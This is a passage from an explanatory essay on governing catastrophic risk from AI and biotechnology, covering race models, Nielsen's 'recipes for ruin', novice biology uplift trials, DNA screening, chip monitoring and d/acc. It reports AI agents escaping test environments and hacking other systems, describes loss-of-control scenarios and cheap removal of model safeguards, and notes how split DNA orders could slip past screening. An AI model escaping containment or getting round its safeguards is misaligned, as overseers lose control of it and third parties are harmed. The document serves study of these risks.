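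Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much this matters. He compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, on an index that combines many tests of ability. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would make a year's progress take just under two years. Ivanov was unsure that it would hold, and companies under a cap would probably put more effort into other ways of improving their models. A cap would usefully delay progress but would limit capability poorly, because capability would keep rising at the same perplexity.

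Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and in the race model such knowledge can be dangerous. Companies already have some idea of their own capability, so publication moves them from the second row of the first table towards the third. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, this lowers the chance of disaster from 56% to 42% when *µ* is 1, but raises it from 3% to about 10% when *µ* is 5. But publication could also help enforce a limit, which requires knowing who has reached it. The model leaves out this benefit because it has no enforcement.

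As Kaplan described Pachocki's idea, each company would individually adopt the common limits and commit not to cross them until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. In the two-team example, a promise of complete safety would be worth 0.5 to each team if both kept it. A team that secretly cut its safety level to 0.82 would raise its own payoff to about 0.54 and reduce its honest rival's to 0.33. The gain from cheating is small, so a modest penalty might prevent it, but somebody outside the race would have to detect the cheating and impose the penalty.

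### Bostrom's later views

Bostrom's later proposals put less weight on a powerful global authority. In a 2025 working paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, he considered letting companies develop human-level AI under government rules while investors worldwide could buy shares in them. A foreigner who owned part of the leading company would gain from its success. In the race model this would lower enmity, though foreign shareholders would still have to trust the company's home government not to seize their shares.

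In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom also discussed *when* to delay. He summed up the best strategy in many of his cases as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they had a system capable of superintelligence, then pause briefly to make it safe before using it fully. During the pause, they could study the actual system instead of guessing what it would be like. Amodei defended his own timing similarly, saying that the models of 2023 had been too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

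Bostrom warned that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. A pause near the end of the race is also the hardest to maintain, because every competitor can see how close they are to winning. A developer could safely pause alone only if its lead were longer than the pause.

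## 2023–2026: would aligned AI still leave the world vulnerable?

Suppose the developers pause for long enough, and the first superintelligence does exactly what its users want. Michael Nielsen argued that the world might still be vulnerable, because some users would want terrible things and an obedient superintelligence could show them how to do them. His main worry was what he called a *recipe for ruin*, a simple, cheap and nearly ungovernable way to cause catastrophe.

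Nielsen developed the argument in three essays between September 2023 and February 2026. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence will greatly speed up scientific discovery.
2. The discoveries may include recipes for ruin.
3. An AI that does what people ask will give such a recipe to somebody who wants to use it, and safeguards will not hold in every AI system.
4. Work on alignment makes AI easier to sell, so powerful AI arrives sooner.
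5. Aligning AI systems will therefore not make the world safe, and may bring the catastrophe closer.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, wrote that the danger of superintelligence lies in the power it confers, whether people or the machines themselves use it. He thought that too much attention to AI takeovers had led people who found a takeover far-fetched to dismiss the whole danger, and people who took it seriously to work on alignment and neglect everything else.

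### How discovery could lead to ruin

Nielsen (2023) himself sets out limits to the first premise in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*. Some problems may be too hard even for a superintelligence. Some research needs expensive equipment, as the search for the Higgs boson needed an enormous particle accelerator. Other facts depend on history, so they have to be observed and can't be worked out from theory alone. For example, a perfect theory of physics would not tell anyone that human cells use DNA.

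Nielsen therefore expected superintelligence to advance fastest where scientists already have very accurate theories. This makes engineered germs somewhat less worrying, because biology is full of historical accidents and usually requires experiments. But AI has already learned to predict the shapes of proteins from public data, so it may be able to make much of its progress using the results of past experiments.

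For the second premise, Nielsen imagined asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could, without arousing suspicion, build a device that destroys the world. The question is about physics and existing technology, not AI, and nobody knows the answer. Nielsen found that people's intuitions about it differed widely and seemed to influence how much they worried about superintelligence.

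His closest historical example is from about 2.4 billion years ago, when some bacteria evolved a new way of using sunlight that released oxygen. The oxygen probably poisoned a great deal of other life. This shows that a change in one kind of microscopic organism can transform a planet, though it happened far too slowly to resemble a weapon.

A recipe for ruin is more extreme than Bostrom's black ball. In a June 2025 postscript, Nielsen acknowledged that Bostrom's dangerous technology could be expensive and difficult to make, while a recipe for ruin is cheap and easy. Nielsen also meant human extinction or the death of more than 90% of people, so the vulnerable world hypothesis could be true even if no recipe for ruin exists.

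In the 2023 essay, Nielsen listed four hopes:

- Recipes for ruin do not exist.
- If they exist, superintelligence cannot find them.
- If it finds them, its safeguards keep people from learning them.
- If people learn them, nobody is both willing and able to use them.

Any one of these would prevent the disaster, so it happens only if all four fail. If each had a 50% chance of failing, the chance of disaster would be about 6%. At 80% it would be 41%, and at 90%, 66%. Nielsen strongly doubted all four. The last two also become less reliable as the number of AI systems and users grows, while the first depends only on what the world is like.

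Alignment is supposed to secure the third hope, but Nielsen gave several reasons to think it could not do so for long. People disagree about what an AI should refuse to do, and he expected armies, criminals and some idealists to want fewer restrictions than today's companies impose. The ideas behind the first safe superintelligence would also help others build less safe ones, at a falling price. Safeguards are also much easier to remove than to create. He cited work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open-weight model to be far more helpful with dangerous biology.

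### Does alignment work make things worse?

Nielsen's fourth premise is about the AI business. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay, which quickly learned racial slurs from its users. Companies later used *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people rate an AI's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. Paul Christiano pioneered this method, which made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely successful product. That success helped start the race between AI companies.

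Nielsen compared alignment to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb explodes. The mechanism makes each bomb safer to own, but it also makes bombs worth having, since nobody would build ones that went off at random.

In 2023 he was torn about whether people should work on alignment, and called this the "alignment dilemma". By June 2025 he had mostly decided against it. He called alignment a form of *market-supplied safety*, meaning safety that companies pay for because their customers want it, and advised people to work instead on governance, slowing AI down, or defences outside the companies. He also said he feared that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made extinction or something similarly bad more likely.

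This last claim fits poorly with his point about the market. If companies will always pay for enough alignment work, they can replace a researcher who leaves, so her decision to stay or go makes little difference. The claim is more convincing for the few people who invent a method years before anyone else would have. The point about the market applies less to research that customers would not notice, such as looking for hidden goals in an AI that behaves well.

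The rest of the conclusion, that aligning AI systems is not enough, does not depend on the fourth premise. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) compared aligning a powerful AI to making a "safe" match. Societies dealt with fire mainly by changing the match's surroundings. By the estimate he used, the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and lost another $55 billion to fires. The protection spending was about 1.6% of US GDP. Bostrom thought his surveillance system might cost a smaller share of world GDP.

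Unlike a match, an AI can sometimes distinguish users who intend harm from those who don't. Comparing the two therefore understates what alignment might achieve, at least while the AI runs on the computers of a company that wants to prevent misuse.

### Could aligned AI refuse, or defend people first?

An AI's developers and its users may want different things. If the developer intends the AI to refuse requests for weapons, an aligned AI will refuse them even when the user insists. A developer might go further and forbid the AI to develop any technology that human institutions cannot yet handle. People foresaw the danger of nuclear chain reactions before anyone had produced one, so a superintelligence might recognise many other dangers early enough to stop.

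Such a rule would have to work in every AI capable of finding the recipe. Suppose each developer has a 95% chance of keeping its safeguards intact, and these chances are independent. As in the unilateralist's curse, the chance that at least one fails rises with the number of developers, from 23% with five to 92% with 50.

Open-weight models make this much harder, because anyone can modify them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests, block a user and repair a weakness after discovering it. It can do none of these things to a copy on somebody else's machine. Safeguards on company-run models can also be weak. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that almost 90% of their participants had little difficulty getting information that could be useful for harm as well as good. (LLMs, or large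 language models, are the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.)

A second reply is that aligned AI could build defences before anyone uses the recipe. Nielsen took this seriously, giving examples such as wearable devices that detect germs and help the body respond, and buildings that keep germs out. Programmes to develop defensive technology already exist. But Nielsen objected that AI may discover threats faster than governments, factories and building sites can put most defences in place.

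The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally quickly, but they reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. If a recipe for a dangerous technology became available to everyone within a few months, a defence like this would arrive too late, even if AI designed the defence in an afternoon. Defences installed in advance would do better, especially if they work against many threats.

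Nielsen also reported a reply from the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, who argued that if the first superintelligence becomes a singleton, a single authority that nobody can challenge, everything depends on whether it is aligned, and that an aligned one could suppress recipes for ruin itself. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be only a means to safety, and that work on it had probably brought a singleton closer while making one less likely. Byrnes's point still seems right if a singleton does form. But to prevent people from running dangerous open-weight models, the singleton would need the kind of global policing that makes people fear one.

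### How long does a lead last?

The leading developers might stay ahead of anyone who wants to misuse AI, and use the time to prepare. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

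Neither figure measures the gap in dangerous biology, which would be the most useful one to know. That gap could be longer if developers of open-weight models leave the relevant data out of training. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, which gives them extra time. But by these figures, an ability that a closed model gains today will typically be available without enforceable safeguards in three to seven months. That is enough time to fix software or warn hospitals, but not to rebuild the ventilation in a country's buildings.

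AI developers often assess only how much danger a new model would add to that posed by existing ones. The AI company Reflection, for example, tested whether its model Beam would help novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than the existing Chinese model Kimi K3 did. Reflection acknowledges in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that the trial was small, involved no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result.

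The comparison is reasonable for a single decision, because withholding a model does little good if an equally helpful one is already available. But if every developer reasons this way, small increases compound. If each of ten releases is 10% more helpful than the last, the tenth will be about 2.6 times as helpful as the model people started with. To stop this, developers in several countries, including companies that have not yet caught up, would have to accept a common limit.

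### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Nielsen's argument is about superintelligence, but researchers can test whether existing AI makes dangerous work easier. Its performance on written questions suggests that it should. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI. It was less clear whether a beginner with such a model could do the work.

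Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest trial of this kind. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

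The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using AI. They had a laboratory, a set of goals and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, and could try each task as often as they liked. The five tasks used harmless materials and ranged from measuring liquids to producing a virus that does not cause disease. Three of the tasks made up the core of the work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence.

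The researchers had planned for a large effect, and a separate survey of forecasters and biology experts had also predicted that AI would help. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe the 77 people surveyed, 30 of whom were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction. Almost everyone in both groups failed:

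| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted in the survey | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the last row, five people succeeded without AI and four with it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The result is statistically compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

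The results for individual tasks suggest that AI did help a little. In the AI group, 69% kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the others. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and got further through most of the intermediate steps. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

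The AI group became less impressed with AI as the weeks passed, while the internet group increasingly believed AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. This fits Endy's view that laboratory work is a craft, which people learn better by watching than by reading.

The participants lacked craft, but they also got bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations with AI and found that the models often gave wrong advice, though newer models were more accurate. If bad advice was a large part of the obstacle, better AI could remove it even if users' manual skills did not improve. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) went further and warned biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience to stop attackers.

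### Other trials and the companies' own ratings

AI helped much more when the work was done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outperformed experts on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison. The AI alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting the most from it.

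AI that can act by itself might therefore help people more than AI that only answers questions. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how AI agents can already run some biological design software for people who could not use it unaided. The same agents let experts test many more designs, an effect the novice trials could not measure.

There is little newer laboratory evidence. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory studies with eight and ten participants, both much too small to settle the matter. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relied on the trial with 153 novices for its main laboratory result. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size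 with the models of late 2026, and Reflection's laboratory trials were at an early stage that November.

AI companies have to decide how to release their models without waiting for such a trial. Anthropic uses two thresholds, a lower one for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with new kinds. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, published in September 2026, the company treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that its more powerful Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

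Anthropic's ratings and the trial do not necessarily conflict. A company may reasonably add safeguards before anyone has proved they are needed, and Anthropic's latest models are far more capable than those the novices used. But the safeguards apply only to Anthropic's own models. If open-weight models are seven months behind in biology, models as capable as those in the trial have been available to download since early 2026.

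### What the trials can say about a Type-1 vulnerability

A Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easily the apocalyptic residual could cause destruction. The trial measured only part of this, how many beginners could do some of the work. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, so the results may make the whole job look easier than it is. But the trial also left out experienced biologists and organised groups, who need less help to become dangerous.

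An average improvement can also be a poor guide to the danger. Suppose 77 of the 7,700 people in Bostrom's illustrative residual could already use some future weapon, and AI multiplies that number by 1.4. Under his assumption that the number of attackers needed is log-uniform, the risk rises by about 8%. If AI made all 7,700 capable, the risk would roughly double. The risk grows much less than the number of capable people because 77 attackers would already be enough for the most destructive weapons.

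This calculation assumes a weapon that is already known. AI could do much more harm by helping someone discover a worse one, as Nielsen feared, and a trial in which beginners repeat established laboratory methods cannot measure that risk. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI had not made advanced biology easy for beginners by mid-2025, but weak evidence about the hypothesis, which concerns inventions that nobody has made yet.

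### When the AI is the dangerous actor

If people put AI in charge of power grids, factories, weapons and large numbers of robots, a misaligned AI could cut off food and electricity using machines that already exist, without needing a recipe for ruin. People who expect this see alignment as the most urgent problem and the search for dangerous inventions as misdirected. Nielsen regarded an AI takeover as a special case of his argument, with the AI itself as the recipe. He admitted the fit was imperfect, because the first superintelligence would probably be extremely expensive to build.

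*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes this danger in more detail. It compares a "state of vulnerability" to a bomb that needs only a spark. In this state, an advanced AI has, or could get, enough ability, resources and access to cause a loss of control once something sets it off, though it need not have done anything wrong yet.

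The cause could be misalignment or what they called a "pure malfunction", in which a well-aligned AI breaks. Their example was an early language model that, when asked about one rare string of characters, explained an unrelated English word. That mistake was harmless, but an equally unexpected one might do harm if the AI were running an army. Solving alignment would therefore remove only one of the two possible causes.

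Their state of vulnerability resembles Bostrom's in that the danger comes from the whole arrangement and can last for years before anything happens. The table shows how the two differ.

| | Bostrom's vulnerable world | *The Loss of Control Playbook* |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what does the damage | People and governments | An AI system |
| What makes the world vulnerable | A dangerous technology in a world with weak policing and global governance | A capable AI with enough access to cause great harm |
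| What sets off the disaster | Malice, fear, self-interest or an accident | Misalignment or malfunction |
| Main protection | Preventive policing and global governance | Limits on where people use AI and what they let it do, with monitoring and emergency plans |

Limits on what an AI can access are much easier to introduce than a world authority. A hospital can let an AI read its records but not change prescriptions, and it does not need another country's agreement to do so. But Stix and colleagues expected competition to weaken such limits, because an AI with more freedom is more useful. This is close to Bostrom's reasoning about races.

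Stix and colleagues concluded that a world in this state would probably lose control of an AI sooner or later, and that "every deployment is a roll of the dice". Whether it would depends on how quickly the risk falls as people gain experience. A constant risk of 1% a year compounds to about 63% over a century. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. The paper did not estimate the risk, and changes in AI systems and their uses could raise it again, so its argument makes an eventual loss of control plausible but not nearly certain.

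Open-weight models weaken this protection too. A developer can restrict what an AI on its own computers has access to, and may be able to switch it off, but cannot recall a copy that someone else has given control of a bank account or a drone. Enforcing the limits everywhere would require inspecting what people run on their own machines, or controlling who can buy enough computing power to run such models.

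## 2019–2026: narrower controls in place of universal surveillance

Governments need not watch everyone if anybody planning a disaster needs something they can monitor. A person making a virus from its genetic sequence needs a company or a machine to make the DNA, and a company training a powerful AI needs thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors could watch the DNA suppliers and the chips and leave everybody else alone. In 2019 Bostrom recommended starting with such measures, but warned that they would cover only some scenarios and might not work for long.

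### Checking who orders DNA

Biologists often order genes online. They send a company the sequence, and the company makes the DNA and mails it to them. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) recalled in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that in 2006 a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer.

DNA suppliers can compare each order with a list of *sequences of concern*, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous germs or toxins. They can also check the customer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* compares standards under which a supplier verifies every customer's identity. If the order contains a sequence of concern, the supplier also checks that the customer is a genuine researcher with a good reason to want it.

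DNA synthesis screening covers only the biological Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which a few people can destroy a great deal. It would do nothing about "easy nukes" and would not stop a government that makes its own DNA.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that ties DNA screening to federal research money. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative describes it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Life scientists with federal funding may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of 50 letters or more, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, whereas the 2024 rules let suppliers vouch for themselves. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

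The policy also covers benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory. These must run only jobs that approved software has authorised, apart from some limited offline use.

Other governments have done less so far:

| Place | Who has to screen | Penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Suppliers of federally funded researchers | Loss of certification or funding | In full force from October 2027 |
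| United Kingdom | Nobody, but guidance asks all suppliers to | None | Guidance published in October 2024 |
| European Union | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA there | Up to 5% of annual global revenue | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| China and India | Nobody, under national rules | None | Some large Chinese suppliers screen voluntarily |

The British guidance is fairly thorough but not legally binding. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, it recommends that suppliers verify identity for every order and have customers update their information every 18 months.

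The American policy leaves out private buyers. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to an estimate in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Many suppliers may screen everyone anyway, but as NTI pointed out, a company with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. An attacker would presumably look for such a company. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of companies that make DNA, signed FAI's open letter asking for a law, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

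Even a law covering every buyer would leave gaps. The Chinese journalist 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relayed several that biologists had described to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt noted that someone could order many pieces too short for screening from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall pointed out that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines, though laboratories already own many, and that people can alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. AI may also design dangerous sequences that are on no screening list.

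Peresson and Stadler (2026), in *Closing the implementation gap*, suggested catching split orders by looking at who is ordering, how often and from which machines. This would work much better if suppliers shared the information, but Mehta and Hopkins thought mistrust between the United States and China could prevent such sharing.

Screening stops more attackers when suppliers share what they detect. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened, and 90% of those recognised an attacker's order, a supplier chosen at random would catch it 72% of the time. An attacker who could try four suppliers without being reported would still have a 73% chance of success. If the first supplier to notice told the police, and they stopped the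 attacker, that chance would fall to 28%.

Rules in one large market also affect suppliers elsewhere. Americans buy roughly 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so Mehta and Hopkins estimated that American requirements covering the whole market could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. An international technical standard has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country has to adopt it.

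### Watching the largest computers

AI chips are in some ways a better bottleneck than DNA. Very few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a cluster large enough to train a leading model uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. This makes chips more like uranium than like the glass and batteries in "easy nukes". Monitoring them would mainly help with Type-2a vulnerabilities, in which a few powerful actors race or threaten one another, because rivals could check that nobody was cheating on an agreement to slow down.

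The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described how governments might monitor the chips used to train AI models in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep training records, and inspectors would later check that snapshots from a sample of chips matched a permitted project. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build a secret cluster.

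The inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If 1% of the chips had been used on a forbidden project, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time, by the same formula as for the unilateralist's curse. This assumes that every chip is on the register and that nobody has tampered with the snapshots. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in securing the hardware and tracking chips through the supply chain.

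The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to do that many, so leaving small clusters unmonitored would be fairly safe.

They might not stay safe for long. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued for four years, the five-year job would take about a month. The draft would therefore also restrict research into better methods. Enforcing that would mean watching people again, though only AI researchers.

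Chip monitoring also does little about a dangerous model after its release, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. It therefore protects against Type-1 misuse only while the dangerous ability requires a large cluster and the developer keeps the model private.

Governments have mostly relied on companies to report on themselves. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required reports on very large computing clusters and training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. No international agreement yet lets one country inspect another's AI chips. A government that agreed to inspections would worry that the inspectors might steal its models.

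### Searching without reading

Researchers have looked for ways to check one fact without exposing other information. Bostrom hoped in 2019 that surveillance could use *structured transparency*, in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and officials see only the information they need. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues developed this idea into a general framework in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020). One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a suitcase is safe without revealing its contents.

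They identified three obstacles. Once people have a copy of some information, nobody can easily control what they do with it. Information is also often bundled, so a customer who proves her age with a driving licence reveals her address too. Appointing a trusted overseer creates another person who has the information and might misuse it.

They also divided the task into five parts and illustrated them with a letter. The envelope stops the postal service from reading it (*input privacy*), and the writer leaves out anything that would let the reader work out a secret (*output privacy*). A signature shows who wrote it (*input verification*), and a wax seal shows that nobody tampered with it (*output verification*). The letter travels in a safe that only the recipient can open, which determines who controls it (*flow governance*).

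Cryptography can do several of these jobs at once. In DNA screening, for example, a supplier may not want to reveal a customer's secret research, and the people who keep the list of dangerous sequences do not want to publish it because terrorists could use it. Cryptography lets the supplier check an order against the list without either side revealing its data to the other. The example below uses small numbers, and every result is the remainder after dividing by 23.

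1. A public formula turns a stretch of the customer's order into a number, say 4.
2. The supplier picks a random secret number, say 3, and calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves 18. It sends the 18 to three independent keyholders, who cannot recover the 4 because they do not know the 3.
3. The keyholders' secret keys are 2, 3 and 4. Each raises 18 to the power of their own key, and they send back 2, 13 and 4.
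4. The supplier multiplies these answers to get 104, which leaves 12.
5. It then cancels its own secret number by raising 12 to the fourth power, which leaves 13. (With these numbers, raising something to the third power and then the fourth gives back the original.)
6. The supplier looks for 13 on a coded list, which the keyholders made earlier by applying the same keys to every dangerous sequence. If 13 is there, the order contains one of them.

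The keyholders learn nothing about the order, and the supplier learns only whether it matches. If one keyholder refuses to take part, nobody can search. Real systems use enormous numbers, so nobody can find the keys by trying every possibility. SecureDNA, a non-profit that Esvelt helped found, offers DNA suppliers free screening based on this kind of method.

The keyholders' consent matters most when somebody wants to add to the list. A government that wanted to search for a banned pamphlet would need all three keyholders to code it. If each independently had a 10% chance of agreeing, all three would agree about once in a thousand attempts. This safeguard requires them to see each item before coding it, and it would be weaker if they all feared the same government, because their decisions would hardly be independent.

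A dishonest supplier could also screen a harmless sequence and then make a different one. Preventing this requires input verification, such as a DNA synthesizer that makes only sequences that have passed screening.

Looking for items on a list is also much easier than recognising suspicious behaviour that nobody has described in advance, as the High-tech Panopticon would have to do. Computers can in principle analyse encrypted video without revealing it, but Trask and colleagues noted that one of the main methods needs heavy computation even for simple tasks. They also warned that a perfectly private system could still serve bad ends, and wrote that an ideal flow of information raises the question "ideal for whom?"

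The same methods could make treaties easier to verify. Researchers have borrowed ideas from cryptography to let inspectors confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) applied the five-part framework to AI. For example, an inspector might confirm, without seeing the model, that a company had run a required safety test. This could help with Type-2a dangers, but only after rivals agree to inspections.

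In 2023, Nielsen proposed a more ambitious goal, which he called *provably beneficial surveillance*. Such a system would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have today. By "provable" he meant very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He offered the idea as an alternative to provably safe AI, which he thought would help only if good people built the AI.

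Nielsen was encouraged by how little harm some existing surveillance seemed to have done. Apple, he wrote, knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the typical citizen. The comparison offers limited reassurance because, as Nielsen partly acknowledged, Apple cannot arrest anybody. He noted that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, no real competition, and few checks by people with different motives, so designers have many improvements left to try. But he thought surveillance tends towards monopoly, which would make competition hard to arrange. He did not offer a design for a system with these safeguards, and nobody has built one.

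### Defence without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wanted to avoid giving anyone that much power. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", in which the "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential. It is a form of differential technological development in which the protective technologies should not depend on a central authority. His examples included air filters, fast vaccines, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true.

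Many of these inventions would protect people without anyone having to identify the attacker. An epidemic shrinks if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose each would normally infect three others. If cleaner air halves that number and masks halve it again, it falls to 0.75 and the outbreak dies out, whether it came from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or a bat. If each would normally infect ten, the same measures reduce the number only to 2.5, and the epidemic keeps growing.

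D/acc therefore suits Type-1 dangers and some accidents best. It could also help with Type-2b, such as by making clean energy so cheap that nobody wanted to burn coal. Its effect on Type-2a is less certain. Hidden submarines make a first strike pointless, but a missile shield might make one safer for the attacker, because it could stop the few missiles the victim had left.

The main objection to Buterin's approach is that some attacks may have no affordable defence. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, called these *dominant recipes for ruin*. His extreme example was a cheap way to make a large black hole on the earth's surface, which he thought logically possible but implausible. The only protection would be to suppress the research leading to it. He considered self-copying material that was easy to create and hard to stop a more serious possibility.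 Buterin's approach offers little against such a weapon, and decentralizing technology could make it easier to obtain.

Buterin accepted that defence alone might not be enough against superintelligence. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested making companies and users legally liable for harm. If that was too weak, he suggested preparing a way to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies renewed their approval each week. The approval would apply to every chip at once, so the bodies could not shut down one country's chips and leave another's running.

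This is a limited form of global governance. Nobody could use the switch to favour an ally, but governments would still have to agree to install it and trust one another not to remove it.

Neither this switch nor most of the defences are in general use. ASHRAE, an American engineering society, published a standard in 2023 for reducing the spread of infection through indoor air, but it is voluntary. Filters and spare hospital capacity cost money every year, even without an attack. According to 王's report, Gronvall wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparations, which would help in natural pandemics too.

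### What governments have built

In 2019 no government had a law aimed specifically at catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, and several do now. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will also require frameworks but will allow only 72 hours for incident reports, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so its maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation is small.

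These two laws mostly make companies disclose what they are doing. Illinois went further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests, so the investigations may show how far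 the Commission's powers extend.

In 2019, when Bostrom published the final version of his paper, at least 75 of 176 countries were already using AI for surveillance, according to Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*. The tools have since become more accurate and easier to carry. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that American immigration officers could identify people by pointing a phone at their faces.

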